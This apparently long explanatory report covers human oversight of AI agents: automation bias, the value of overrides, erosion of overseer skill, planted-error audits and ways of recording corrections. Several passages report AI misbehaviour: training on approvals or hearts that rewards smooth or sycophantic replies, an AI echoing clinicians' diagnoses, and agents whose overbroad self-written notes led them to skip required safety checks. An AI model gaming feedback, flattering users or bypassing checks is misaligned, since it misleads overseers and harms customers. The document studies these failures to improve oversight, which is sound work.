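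Those scores put limits on *c* and *f*. In the bird task, people must have fixed at least 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never changed a right answer to a wrong one. In the hotel task, they must have made at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers wrong, even if they fixed no errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A clerk who knows returns better than the agent is like the people in the bird task. If the clerk's corrections make the agent better than the clerk, the same review could start to lower accuracy.

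These averages count every error equally. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth keeping even if average accuracy falls. The experiments also used older AI, most of it not generative. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on overseeing advanced AI, notes that the overall loss disappears when the analysis includes only studies from 2022 and 2023.

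In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 effect sizes could go into the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so some extraction errors may remain. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although other features of those experiments might explain that.

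The experiments may also underrate people who have time to learn a system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. A typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. In those conditions, people working with AI did slightly better than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger (*g* = 0.12). Without feedback, they did slightly worse (*g* = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback. Still, a clerk who never hears what happened after an approval has little chance to learn where the agent goes wrong.

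### Automation bias

People can miss an error they would have noticed unaided because a machine has already given them an answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this effect with 27 radiologists reading 50 mammograms. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, part of a standard scale for describing breast findings, while the screen showed a category they believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

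| Radiologists | Number | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. Even the very experienced group fixed fewer than half of the errors. Its members averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The radiologists also did not follow about a fifth of the correct suggestions. If these rates hold for the set of 40, the inexperienced group got about 62% right and the very experienced group about 71%, compared with 70% for someone who copied every suggestion.

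Some departures from a correct suggestion aren't errors in the ordinary sense, because two competent radiologists can disagree about a category. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well these radiologists would have done alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the experiment strong evidence that the bias exists, because it compares each reader's performance on right and wrong suggestions. But the review advises against applying the percentages to real clinics, since the radiologists were responding to a simulated product. If a real tool erred less often, radiologists might trust it more and find its errors harder to catch.

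Experience protected readers more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 scans with and without an AI's markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the markings, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way.

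Language models can also mislead doctors trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other physicians, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all the harm came from the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points.

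The physicians could have ignored the chatbot, but they still did worse when it was wrong. In Anthropic's coding experiment, people refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, but they had to answer each prompt before the agent could continue. That gave them a reason to answer quickly, so automation bias may explain only part of the low refusal rate.

### When overruling the system helps

In these experiments, the researchers know the right answer and the reviewer has no information that the AI lacks. At work, an expert may know something the AI doesn't, and the value of overruling the AI largely depends on whether they do.

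Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial. The data came from a US city between October 2016 and March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. An algorithm gave each defendant a risk score and recommended whether to release them, and the judge could overrule it. Researchers can observe misconduct only among defendants whom a judge released, so Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to estimate how accurate the overrides were.

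"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to use more relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events. The value of review therefore depends heavily on who does it, and a company that measures only the average effect of its reviewers' changes to an agent's drafts could miss both the reviewer whose changes it should always accept and the one who should leave the drafts alone.

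The shop also has a version of the missing-outcome problem. When a clerk changes the agent's refusal to a refund, nobody sees whether the customer would have accepted the refusal, so the ticket history records only how the clerk's answer turned out.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested the effect of letting merchants at a car spare parts retailer override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by almost 6% overall. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones. A growing product's short sales history gives the tool little data, and a merchant who talks to garages may know more. For an old product, the sales history already contains most of what the merchant knows.

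People given discretion can also act on habits unrelated to local knowledge. When a pharmacy chain let its local managers set prices, they did not use this power for two months and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive, according to *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing*.

Demand planners, who use their judgment to adjust a computer's sales forecasts, show a similar split. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that the adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often did harm. A planner usually needs a specific reason to make a large change, such as a promotion the software doesn't know about, but may make a small one just to tinker. Upward adjustments helped much less often than downward ones, which suggests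 the planners were too optimistic.

People can notice when a system has gone wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues (2022) studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where a fault had caused a risk tool to show some staff the wrong score. After the tool was introduced, the staff's decisions generally moved closer to its recommendations, but staff were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong. They took the calls themselves and could look up a family's records, so they could judge a case without relying on the score.

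The returns clerk who knows about the January exception has this kind of private information, but a clerk who changes a correct refusal because the customer sounds upset probably doesn't. Private information is also the most useful thing the agent can learn from a correction. Once the agent has learned it, the clerk has less reason to override the agent in similar cases.

### Whether oversight weakens the overseer

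An expert can also catch a smaller share of errors over time if working with AI erodes the skill needed to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a relative drop of about a fifth.

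The study was observational and involved 19 experienced doctors. It didn't randomly assign doctors or patients to have AI or go without, so a change in the patients, the workload or the choice of cases for AI could account for some of the drop. Doctors used to on-screen markings might also do badly for a few weeks without them and then recover. The result fits Bainbridge's warning that unused skills fade, but it doesn't establish how much skill the doctors lost or how long the loss would last.

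In their 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents get worse at it, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent that rarely needs help gives its user little practice. The user stops looking for evidence, understands less of what the agent is doing and begins to rely on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests.

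Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak oversight could affect training. Suppose the shop's tired clerks approve any reply that reads smoothly, and the shop treats each approval as a sign of quality. Training on those approvals would make the agent's replies read more smoothly, whether or not they became more accurate, and the clerks would find errors even harder to spot. This could happen without anyone intending it, as long as the clerks approve some incorrect replies.

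Mitchell and colleagues' view that supervising agents gradually wears down the supervisor is plausible, but it combines findings that researchers have mostly established separately. The colonoscopy study measured doctors who used AI while doing the work themselves, and the mammography experiment measured trust within a single session. Neither followed people who supervised an agent for months. Some of the other evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite is weaker still, such as developers' own accounts of losing concentration and early brain recordings of people who wrote essays with a chatbot. A long-term study of supervisors would be a much better test.

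Nearly all measurements of how reliably experts find and fix errors concern a single answer, such as a category or a diagnosis. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of people overseeing agents in a computational biology laboratory, describes three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it as it happens, and steering the agent. Reading a mammogram with an AI's suggestion resembles auditing. There is far less evidence on how many errors people catch while they monitor or steer an agent through dozens of steps.

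### Remedies and how they perform

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies for companies that build or use agents. Software can make reviewers record a decision before seeing the agent's, or group related actions so that reviewers can judge them together. It can also automatically check whatever needs no judgment. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They can also stop rewarding reviewers for speed, and prevent anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it. Some of these measures, such as breaks and rotations, work even if reviewers don't notice that their attention has slipped.

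They think better interfaces alone would not be enough, because an explanation can be wrong and a tired person may not read it. They acknowledge that users may dislike systems that discourage overreliance. The remedies also take time, so it matters which have worked in tests.

One proposed remedy is for experts to make their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer, because people who see an answer first tend to stick to it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when its recommendation came first.

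Experts who defer less to an AI do not always make better decisions. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 clinicians up to six written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some clinicians saw the AI's diagnosis first, and others had to give their own first. The system then compared the two diagnoses and criticised each. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did better than the 75% that clinicians scored with conventional resources. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first did significantly better than those who gave their own first, by about nine points.

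One reason may be that the AI deferred to the clinician. When clinicians went first, the AI could read their answers before giving its own. In 48% of a sample of those cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses, compared with 3% when it had gone first. The AI's second opinion was much less independent than it looked. A shop that tries this remedy could avoid this problem by hiding the clerk's decision from the agent until the agent has produced its draft.

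Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so their trial provides little evidence on whether going first protects people from bad advice. It was also too small to reliably detect a difference of a few points. Going first reduces the work the agent saves the shop, because a clerk who decides every case before opening the draft has already done much of the agent's job. The shop might require it only for expensive cases and a random sample of the rest.

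**Independent evidence.** A more direct remedy is to signal to reviewers which answers are doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark, along with a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

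The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects. The traffic light seems more likely to have mattered, because it flagged particular cases. Its value depends on whether the three rating models avoid the chatbot's mistakes. If the shop's agent and its checker both use a returns policy that leaves out the January exception, the light will be green each time the agent wrongly refuses a return because of that omission.

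An agent's explanation of its answer does not reliably help experts catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians saw a model's answer and later its reasoning. When the answer was misleading, they often did no better or did worse, and seeing the reasoning did not remove this effect. The wider evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in *AutoAnalysis* they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

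Berger and colleagues offer a possible reason for the disagreement. When participants got explanations but never learned the right answers, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both explanations and the right answers, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but it was uncertain and came from only 24 effect sizes. Explanations may help once people have seen enough outcomes to know when to trust them. The shop could give its clerks that experience by telling them each week which replies they approved led to a complaint or a reversal.

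**Planted errors.** Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the agent's outputs to see whether the reviewer finds them. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Anthropic's dangerous commands and the false suggestions in the medical trials were planted errors too. They show that the method can measure a catch rate, and they revealed weaknesses that approval figures would not have shown. There is little evidence on whether regular planting also raises the catch rate of people who oversee AI agents.

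The measurement alone would be useful to the shop. Suppose it plants 25 wrong drafts over a month, with software to stop any that the clerk approves from reaching a customer. If the clerk catches 20, the estimate of *c* is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 91%. Even this wide an interval narrows the threshold for sending a case to review to between 5.4% and 7.9%, if the shop's other figures stay the same. At $6 each, the 25 reviews would cost $150. The planted errors would have to resemble the agent's real ones, because a clerk who catches absurd refunds may still miss a plausible refusal.

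Planted errors don't measure *f*, but a second clerk could, by comparing the agent's original drafts with the first clerk's edited versions without knowing which is which. Mitchell and colleagues caution that monitoring reviewers in such ways is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Clerks who expect to lose pay over a missed error have a reason to change anything that looks slightly odd, which would raise both *f* and *c*.

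## Recording a correction so that a system can learn from it

When the clerk catches the agent wrongly refusing to take back the headphones, the shop's software can record the correction in several ways, from one click on "reject" to a whole conversation that the clerk handles instead of the agent.

### Seven records of one refund

| Form | What the clerk records | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
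| Approve or reject | The draft refusal is wrong. | Whether the fault is in the decision, the facts or the tone |
| Choice between two drafts | A polite refusal is better than a curt one. | Whether either draft was fit to send |
| Direct edit | The refusal becomes a refund. | Why, and who else should get one |
| Written reason | The shop takes back Christmas presents until the end of January. | How to word the reply |
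| Missing document | No help page covers Christmas presents, so the clerk adds one. | Whether the agent will find the page and follow it |
| Scoring criterion | A reply about a December purchase must not refuse before asking if it was a present. | What to do once the customer answers |
| Takeover | The clerk asks the customer, checks the order and pays the refund. | What the agent would have done next |

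A rejection costs the clerk almost nothing and carries little information. If the clerk rejects a share *p* of drafts, the average verdict carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is one bit when half of the drafts are bad, 0.47 when one in ten is, and 0.08 when one in a hundred is. An approve-or-reject button therefore teaches the agent less per click as the agent improves. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, place written criticism between a bare score and a full demonstration. It can point to the error, name the broken rule or suggest a fix, and it takes less work than writing the whole answer.

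Choosing between two drafts has a similar limit. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that people find it easier to compare two outputs than to rate one, and do so more consistently. But each choice gives little information, and a model trained on choices can attribute them to the wrong feature. If the clerk prefers the polite refusal, the agent may learn that the curt one failed for lack of politeness. Some interfaces let people mark two outputs as incomparable, then drop the pair from the data. When the clerk marks both drafts wrong, the shop would do better to store two rejections.

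In theory, comparisons do have one advantage over edits. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) represents the expert's goal as a set of weights *w* on measurable features Φ of the agent's behaviour. If the expert prefers behaviour *a* to behaviour *b*, then

w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) ≥ 0,

which rules out some values of *w*. A correction always compares two behaviours that started from the same situation, whereas an expert can rank any two, such as the agent's handling of the headphones and its handling of a broken kettle. The paper proves that comparisons can therefore pin down *w* more tightly than corrections can. The proof concerns everything an expert could in principle compare, so it doesn't show that one comparison teaches more than one edit.

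An edit gives the learner an example of a good reply and a comparison with the original draft, since the clerk presumably thinks the new version is better. The comparison is lost if the software doesn't keep that draft. In a takeover there may be no finished draft to keep, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that the learner can then only estimate what the agent would have done. A person may also take over when the agent hasn't erred. Participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) also stepped in to impose preferences they hadn't stated, or to prevent a mistake the agent had not yet made.

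People seldom write down the general rule unless prompted. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), participants chose between editing an agent's plan and writing to the agent based on how much they wanted to change. Of their 178 written messages, 169 were instructions for rewriting the plan. Studies reviewed by Kaufmann and colleagues found that instructions work best for short tasks and closely directed agents, while descriptions of the desired result work better when the agent has more freedom. A clerk in a hurry will probably write "refund this customer", so the software may need to ask why. Messages also leave things out, and the agents in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* improved more when they could learn from edits and plan changes as well as messages.

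Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much each extra level of detail in feedback helps models fix errors. They planted errors in good answers to hard questions, mostly in mathematics and software, and asked models to repair them. Qwen3-8B, a small model, fixed 49% of the errors without feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. The more capable Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86%, 90%, 93% and 96% under the same four conditions.

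A language model wrote this feedback, and the test measured repairs to the same answer, so it doesn't show which form of feedback best prevents later mistakes. Detailed feedback helped the stronger model less because that model could find most of the planted errors on its own, but no model could work out the shop's unwritten January exception without help.

A scoring criterion takes more thought to write, but the shop can apply it to every later draft and use it in held-out tests. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, a language model turned the experts' edits and comments into criteria, which the experts could correct. The agents' first drafts scored 82% for writing and 66% for charts on these criteria. The same drafts scored 98% and 89% on criteria that a language model had written from the task description alone. Criteria that people wrote caught about as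 many faults in the writing as those drawn from corrections, but fewer in the charts.

This comparison favours the criteria drawn from corrections, because the experts had made those corrections to the same drafts. Even so, a model that writes its own grading sheet clearly leaves out much of what experts care about. About 70% of each person's criteria were shared by most other participants, and the rest were personal. If the shop stores the clerk's name with each criterion, it can later check whether colleagues agree.

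### Airbnb's pilot

Airbnb collected several of these records in a pilot while its support staff answered customers. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot; the "agent" in the title is the human support worker. Airbnb's software searches about ten thousand documents for 75 candidates, ranks them, and passes the best eight to a language model, which drafts a suggested reply for the worker.

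For each annotated case, the worker saw two drafts in random order and recorded four things:

1. which draft was better, and by how much;
2. whether they would use it, and why;
3. whether each document behind the draft was relevant;
4. what knowledge was missing, such as a policy or an unrecorded practice.

Forty workers annotated more than 5,000 cases from US customers, each handling about 11 a day. They worked on a messaging channel where customers expect a reply within hours. The median times for the four steps were, in order, 1.3 minutes, just under a minute, 1.9 minutes and 1.6 minutes. These add up to nearly six minutes a case, or about an hour a day for each worker. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless report that the annotators stayed about as productive as their coworkers. For the shop, where a three-minute check costs $6, a record this full would cost about $11.50 more.

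Human reviewers and a language model assessed the annotations by looking for conflicts between what workers recorded and what they wrote to the customer. For example, a worker might mark the cancellation policy as irrelevant and then rely on it in the reply. The agreement score measures consistency, so a worker who made the same mistake in both the annotation and the reply would still score well.

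Airbnb had previously collected annotations offline, using spreadsheets and a separate labelling tool on logged and simulated cases. Agreement was higher when annotations were collected during live work. It rose from 0.436 to 0.923 on the relevance of documents, from 0.635 to 0.832 on the choice between drafts, and from 0.721 to 0.775 on the decision to use a draft. The offline tool could not capture missing knowledge well enough to allow a comparison.

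Airbnb then retrained its models on each set of annotations.

| Measure | Before retraining | Offline annotations | Live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the 75 (recall) | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top eight that are relevant (precision) | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources a person cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
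| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Live annotation did best on every measure, but offline annotation alone produced 60% of the gain in helpfulness. The test cases were the latest tenth of the live annotations, which probably gave the models trained on live data an advantage. The helpfulness score also came from automated evaluators that agreed with experts only about 80% of the time.

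People preferred the retrained system's replies in 60% of comparisons and the old system's in 33%, and workers' adoption of the system's suggestions rose by 4.5% after retraining. Both results compare the system before and after retraining, so they don't show how much of the improvement required live annotation. The clearest advantage of live annotation may be speed, because it cut the time to update the models from three months to weeks.

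Stronger models gained less. Helpfulness rose from 0.379 to 0.606 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for the 70-billion-parameter version, the largest tested. Zhao and colleagues call the effect on the largest model's helpfulness mixed. A company that starts with a strong model might see much smaller improvements. The pilot was also short and limited to one company and to English. Zhao and colleagues warn that workers could tire of annotating over a longer period.

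### When to ask and what to discard

In a further experiment with about 2,000 cases, some workers annotated while handling the case and others did it afterwards. The timing made a clear difference only for missing knowledge, where agreement was 76.5% for immediate annotation and 63.9% for delayed when assessed with a language model. The gap was about half as large when human reviewers assessed it, at 76.8% and 70.3%. Workers who annotate later may forget which fact they had to look up. Zhao and colleagues recommend asking about missing knowledge immediately, if the customer can wait, and asking the other questions after the reply.

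In this experiment, agreement on relevance was about 95% even when workers annotated afterwards, so a fresh memory of the case can't explain the jump from 0.436 to 0.923. The cause is more likely the better tool or the fact that the annotators had handled the case themselves. Agreement on the choice between drafts was only about 67% at either time, close to the offline figure and well below the 0.832 from the main pilot, so the apparent improvement in that signal is much less certain.

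Airbnb also used a language model to discard weak records, including annotations that contradicted the worker's reply. The filter removed 14.3% of the examples for the search and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies. Filtering raised recall from 0.670 to 0.708 and the overlap in cited sources from 0.112 to 0.131, while the other measures barely changed. Without the filter, live annotations gave the same recall as offline ones.

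The search model did best when it trained on both the annotations reviewers had accepted and those they had questioned, so discarding the questioned ones would have made it worse. The ranking model did better with accepted annotations only.

Recording which drafts workers adopted can also make up for a weakness in recording which ones they preferred. Training on clear preferences between drafts raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the overlap in cited sources from 0.123 to 0.109. When Airbnb kept only the preferences where the worker had also adopted the draft, helpfulness was 0.718 and the overlap rose to 0.137. Workers may have preferred drafts that read well, as the clerk preferred the polite refusal, but applied a stricter standard to the drafts they sent.

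### Feedback nobody asked for

Customers also reveal mistakes without filling in a form. After the agent refuses the headphones, the customer may write "But they were a present", ask again in different words, or leave. Researchers call such signals implicit feedback. In an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence, and replies, "I said YES or NO only", which shows that the extra words were the mistake.

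Other complaints contain less information. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections, reports of failure and interruptions. One user asked for a change to a README file, saw the agent running installation commands, stopped it, and repeated the request word for word. The repetition shows that something went wrong, but the mistake can be identified only from the record of the agent's actions.

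Silence is harder to interpret. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users often abandoned a chatbot because they didn't know they could give it feedback. If the shop counted every customer who stopped writing as satisfied, it could record the agent's worst refusals as successes.

Praise can mislead too. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. In a live test, the version trained most heavily for hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness and safety scores had fallen in earlier tests. Too much of this training also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" OpenAI had a similar problem when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of GPT-4o. It began withdrawing the update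 three days after release because the model had become too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the ratings probably contributed, along with other changes.

Implicit signals can still be useful in large numbers. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trained its Composer 1.5 model on signals from live use. In a test on users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. Cursor says the signal is noisy and needs large batches of data, which an organization with 2,000 cases a day may not have.

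### Two findings on annoyed follow-ups

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat, to test whether a user's complaint helps a model answer other people's questions. In a sample they annotated by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative. Their automatic detector, which used GPT-4o-mini, found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

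In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that had drawn complaints. One set of rewrites used only the original request, and the other also used the complaint. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on about 20,000 rewrites of each kind. They compared the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users.

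On MT-Bench, using the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it lowered scores in all four. With WildChat data, for example, Mistral scored 51.7 after training on rewrites that ignored the complaints and 31.8 after training on rewrites that used them. Vicuna scored lower than it had before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely.

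Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. Besides using planted errors, they took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had models revise the answers with and without seeing the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89% of the problems with the complaint and 70% without it, while Qwen3-8B fixed 53% with it and 26% without.

They also found that automated judges often miss these improvements. They selected planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with feedback, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare the revisions made with and without feedback. The judge picked the revision that fixed the error in only 55% of cases. In the real conversations it did so in 34%, although that result is less reliable because people and the language model often disagreed about whether a revision had solved the problem. The judge tended to reward changes of style. Judges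 also did worse on errors that a model could not fix without help, which suggests that the feedback supplied something the models lacked.

The two findings are compatible because they mostly concern different uses of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a complaint helps to repair the answer it is about. Liu and colleagues trained models on the repaired answers and tested them on new questions, where a repair that suited one user can be wrong for the next. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Their model classified only 48% of real complaints as containing a lesson that applies to everyone who asks the same question. Liu and colleagues did not filter out complaints that lacked such a lesson before training, so their models may have learned many individual preferences as general rules.

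Unreliable judges explain another part of the disagreement. When Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of rewrite on LMSYS, their automated scorer preferred the one that used the complaint 19% of the time, or 48% when the scorer could see the complaint. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of whether the rewrites solved the user's problem. A language model also graded the two benchmarks, so a preference for style could have affected those results. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so their work can't show that this preference caused the losses on WildBench.

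A complaint is more useful to the shop as a reason to escalate a case than as direct training data. The agent can tell from either "But they were a present" or "I'd rather have a voucher" that its reply was unsatisfactory. A clerk can see that the first suggests a rule for every customer in January, while the second concerns only one customer.

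## Storing corrections as memories and rules the agent reads

When a clerk sees that a correction applies to every customer in January, the simplest way to get it into the agent is context adaptation, which means changing the text the agent reads.

*Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)*, a case study by Databricks, which sells data and AI software, describes a hosted database company's agent that answers technical questions. A user asks how to extract part of a date in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The agent suggests the function weekofyear(), which works in MySQL and MariaDB but not in PostgreSQL, the system the company's users prefer. An expert comments that answers must work in PostgreSQL.

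For that comment to improve later answers, five things have to happen.

1. Generalise. A program, usually a language model, turns the comment into an instruction for future work, such as "When writing SQL, use only functions that PostgreSQL supports."
2. Set the scope. The instruction should cover a later question about the difference between two dates in SQL. It should not touch "Should I use matplotlib or seaborn for this chart?", which is about two charting tools for Python.
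3. Store. The system saves the instruction, ideally with its scope, the expert's name and the original exchange, so that someone can check it or withdraw it later.
4. Retrieve. When a new question arrives, the system looks for stored instructions that bear on it.
5. Place. The system puts those instructions into the text that the agent reads just before it makes the relevant decision.

Databricks singles out two hard problems: deciding which later cases a comment applies to (scope) and which component of the agent should change (assignment).

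### Which cases a comment covers

The expert's comment fits many possible rules. It could apply to questions about dates, to all SQL questions, to everything the agent writes about databases, or only to the expert's own team. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of robots that learn from yes-or-no verdicts, describes the problems with rules that are too narrow or too broad. If the rule is too narrow, the agent repeats the mistake in a new setting, such as by suggesting a text function that only MySQL has. If it is too broad, it rules out acceptable actions, and the person who asked about charts might get an irrelevant explanation of PostgreSQL.

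*CRAFT* uses a "scope ladder". If the robot has already received feedback on an action in a nearly identical situation, it follows that feedback. Otherwise, the system combines predictions from its memories, a list of possible rules, and an extra learner for requirements the rules can't express. It gives the most weight to whichever has best predicted people's feedback so far. Under this scheme, the PostgreSQL comment would immediately settle a repeat of the same date question, but a broader SQL rule would gain weight only by predicting feedback well.

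Databricks' agent keeps every comment and judges which ones are relevant when a new question comes in. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that sets each rule's scope in advance. It extracts from the user's own words the behaviour they want, where it applies, and any conditions and exceptions. If the scope remains unclear, the rule stays inactive. Instructions that concern only the current task never become rules, and *MindMemOS* (2026) also keeps such instructions out of long-term storage.

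Agents that write their own notes tend to make them too broad. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) separate two ways an agent can end up acting on a note in a case where the original conversation doesn't justify it. If the note covers that case, it was written too broadly, as "Always use PostgreSQL" would be. If the note doesn't cover the case, the agent stretched it while reading.

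To measure this, Liang and colleagues had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. The agents wrote notes for future sessions. On a five-level scale, a language model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average. The researchers then gave the agents simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as changing a payment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check in less than 1% of runs without notes and in 66% to 81% of runs with them, depending on the kind of task. With notes, Opus 4.7 skipped a check in 35% to 58% of runs.

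Giving these two models the original conversation instead of the note reduced the harm in every comparison, but they still skipped checks in 10% to 60% of runs. This is a good reason to store the expert's exact words. Proofreading the notes would not solve the problem either, because how broad a note looked did not consistently predict how much harm it did. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out such failures and tested mostly Claude models, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. A permission to skip checks is also more dangerous when applied too broadly than a preference for one kind of SQL.

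### Finding the rule in time

Most systems retrieve memories by similarity. They convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with related meanings end up close together. Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, combine this with a keyword search. A stored text *n* gets the score

RRF(n) = 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂),

where *r*₁ is its rank by meaning and *r*₂ its rank by keywords. A text that comes first by meaning and third by keywords scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032.

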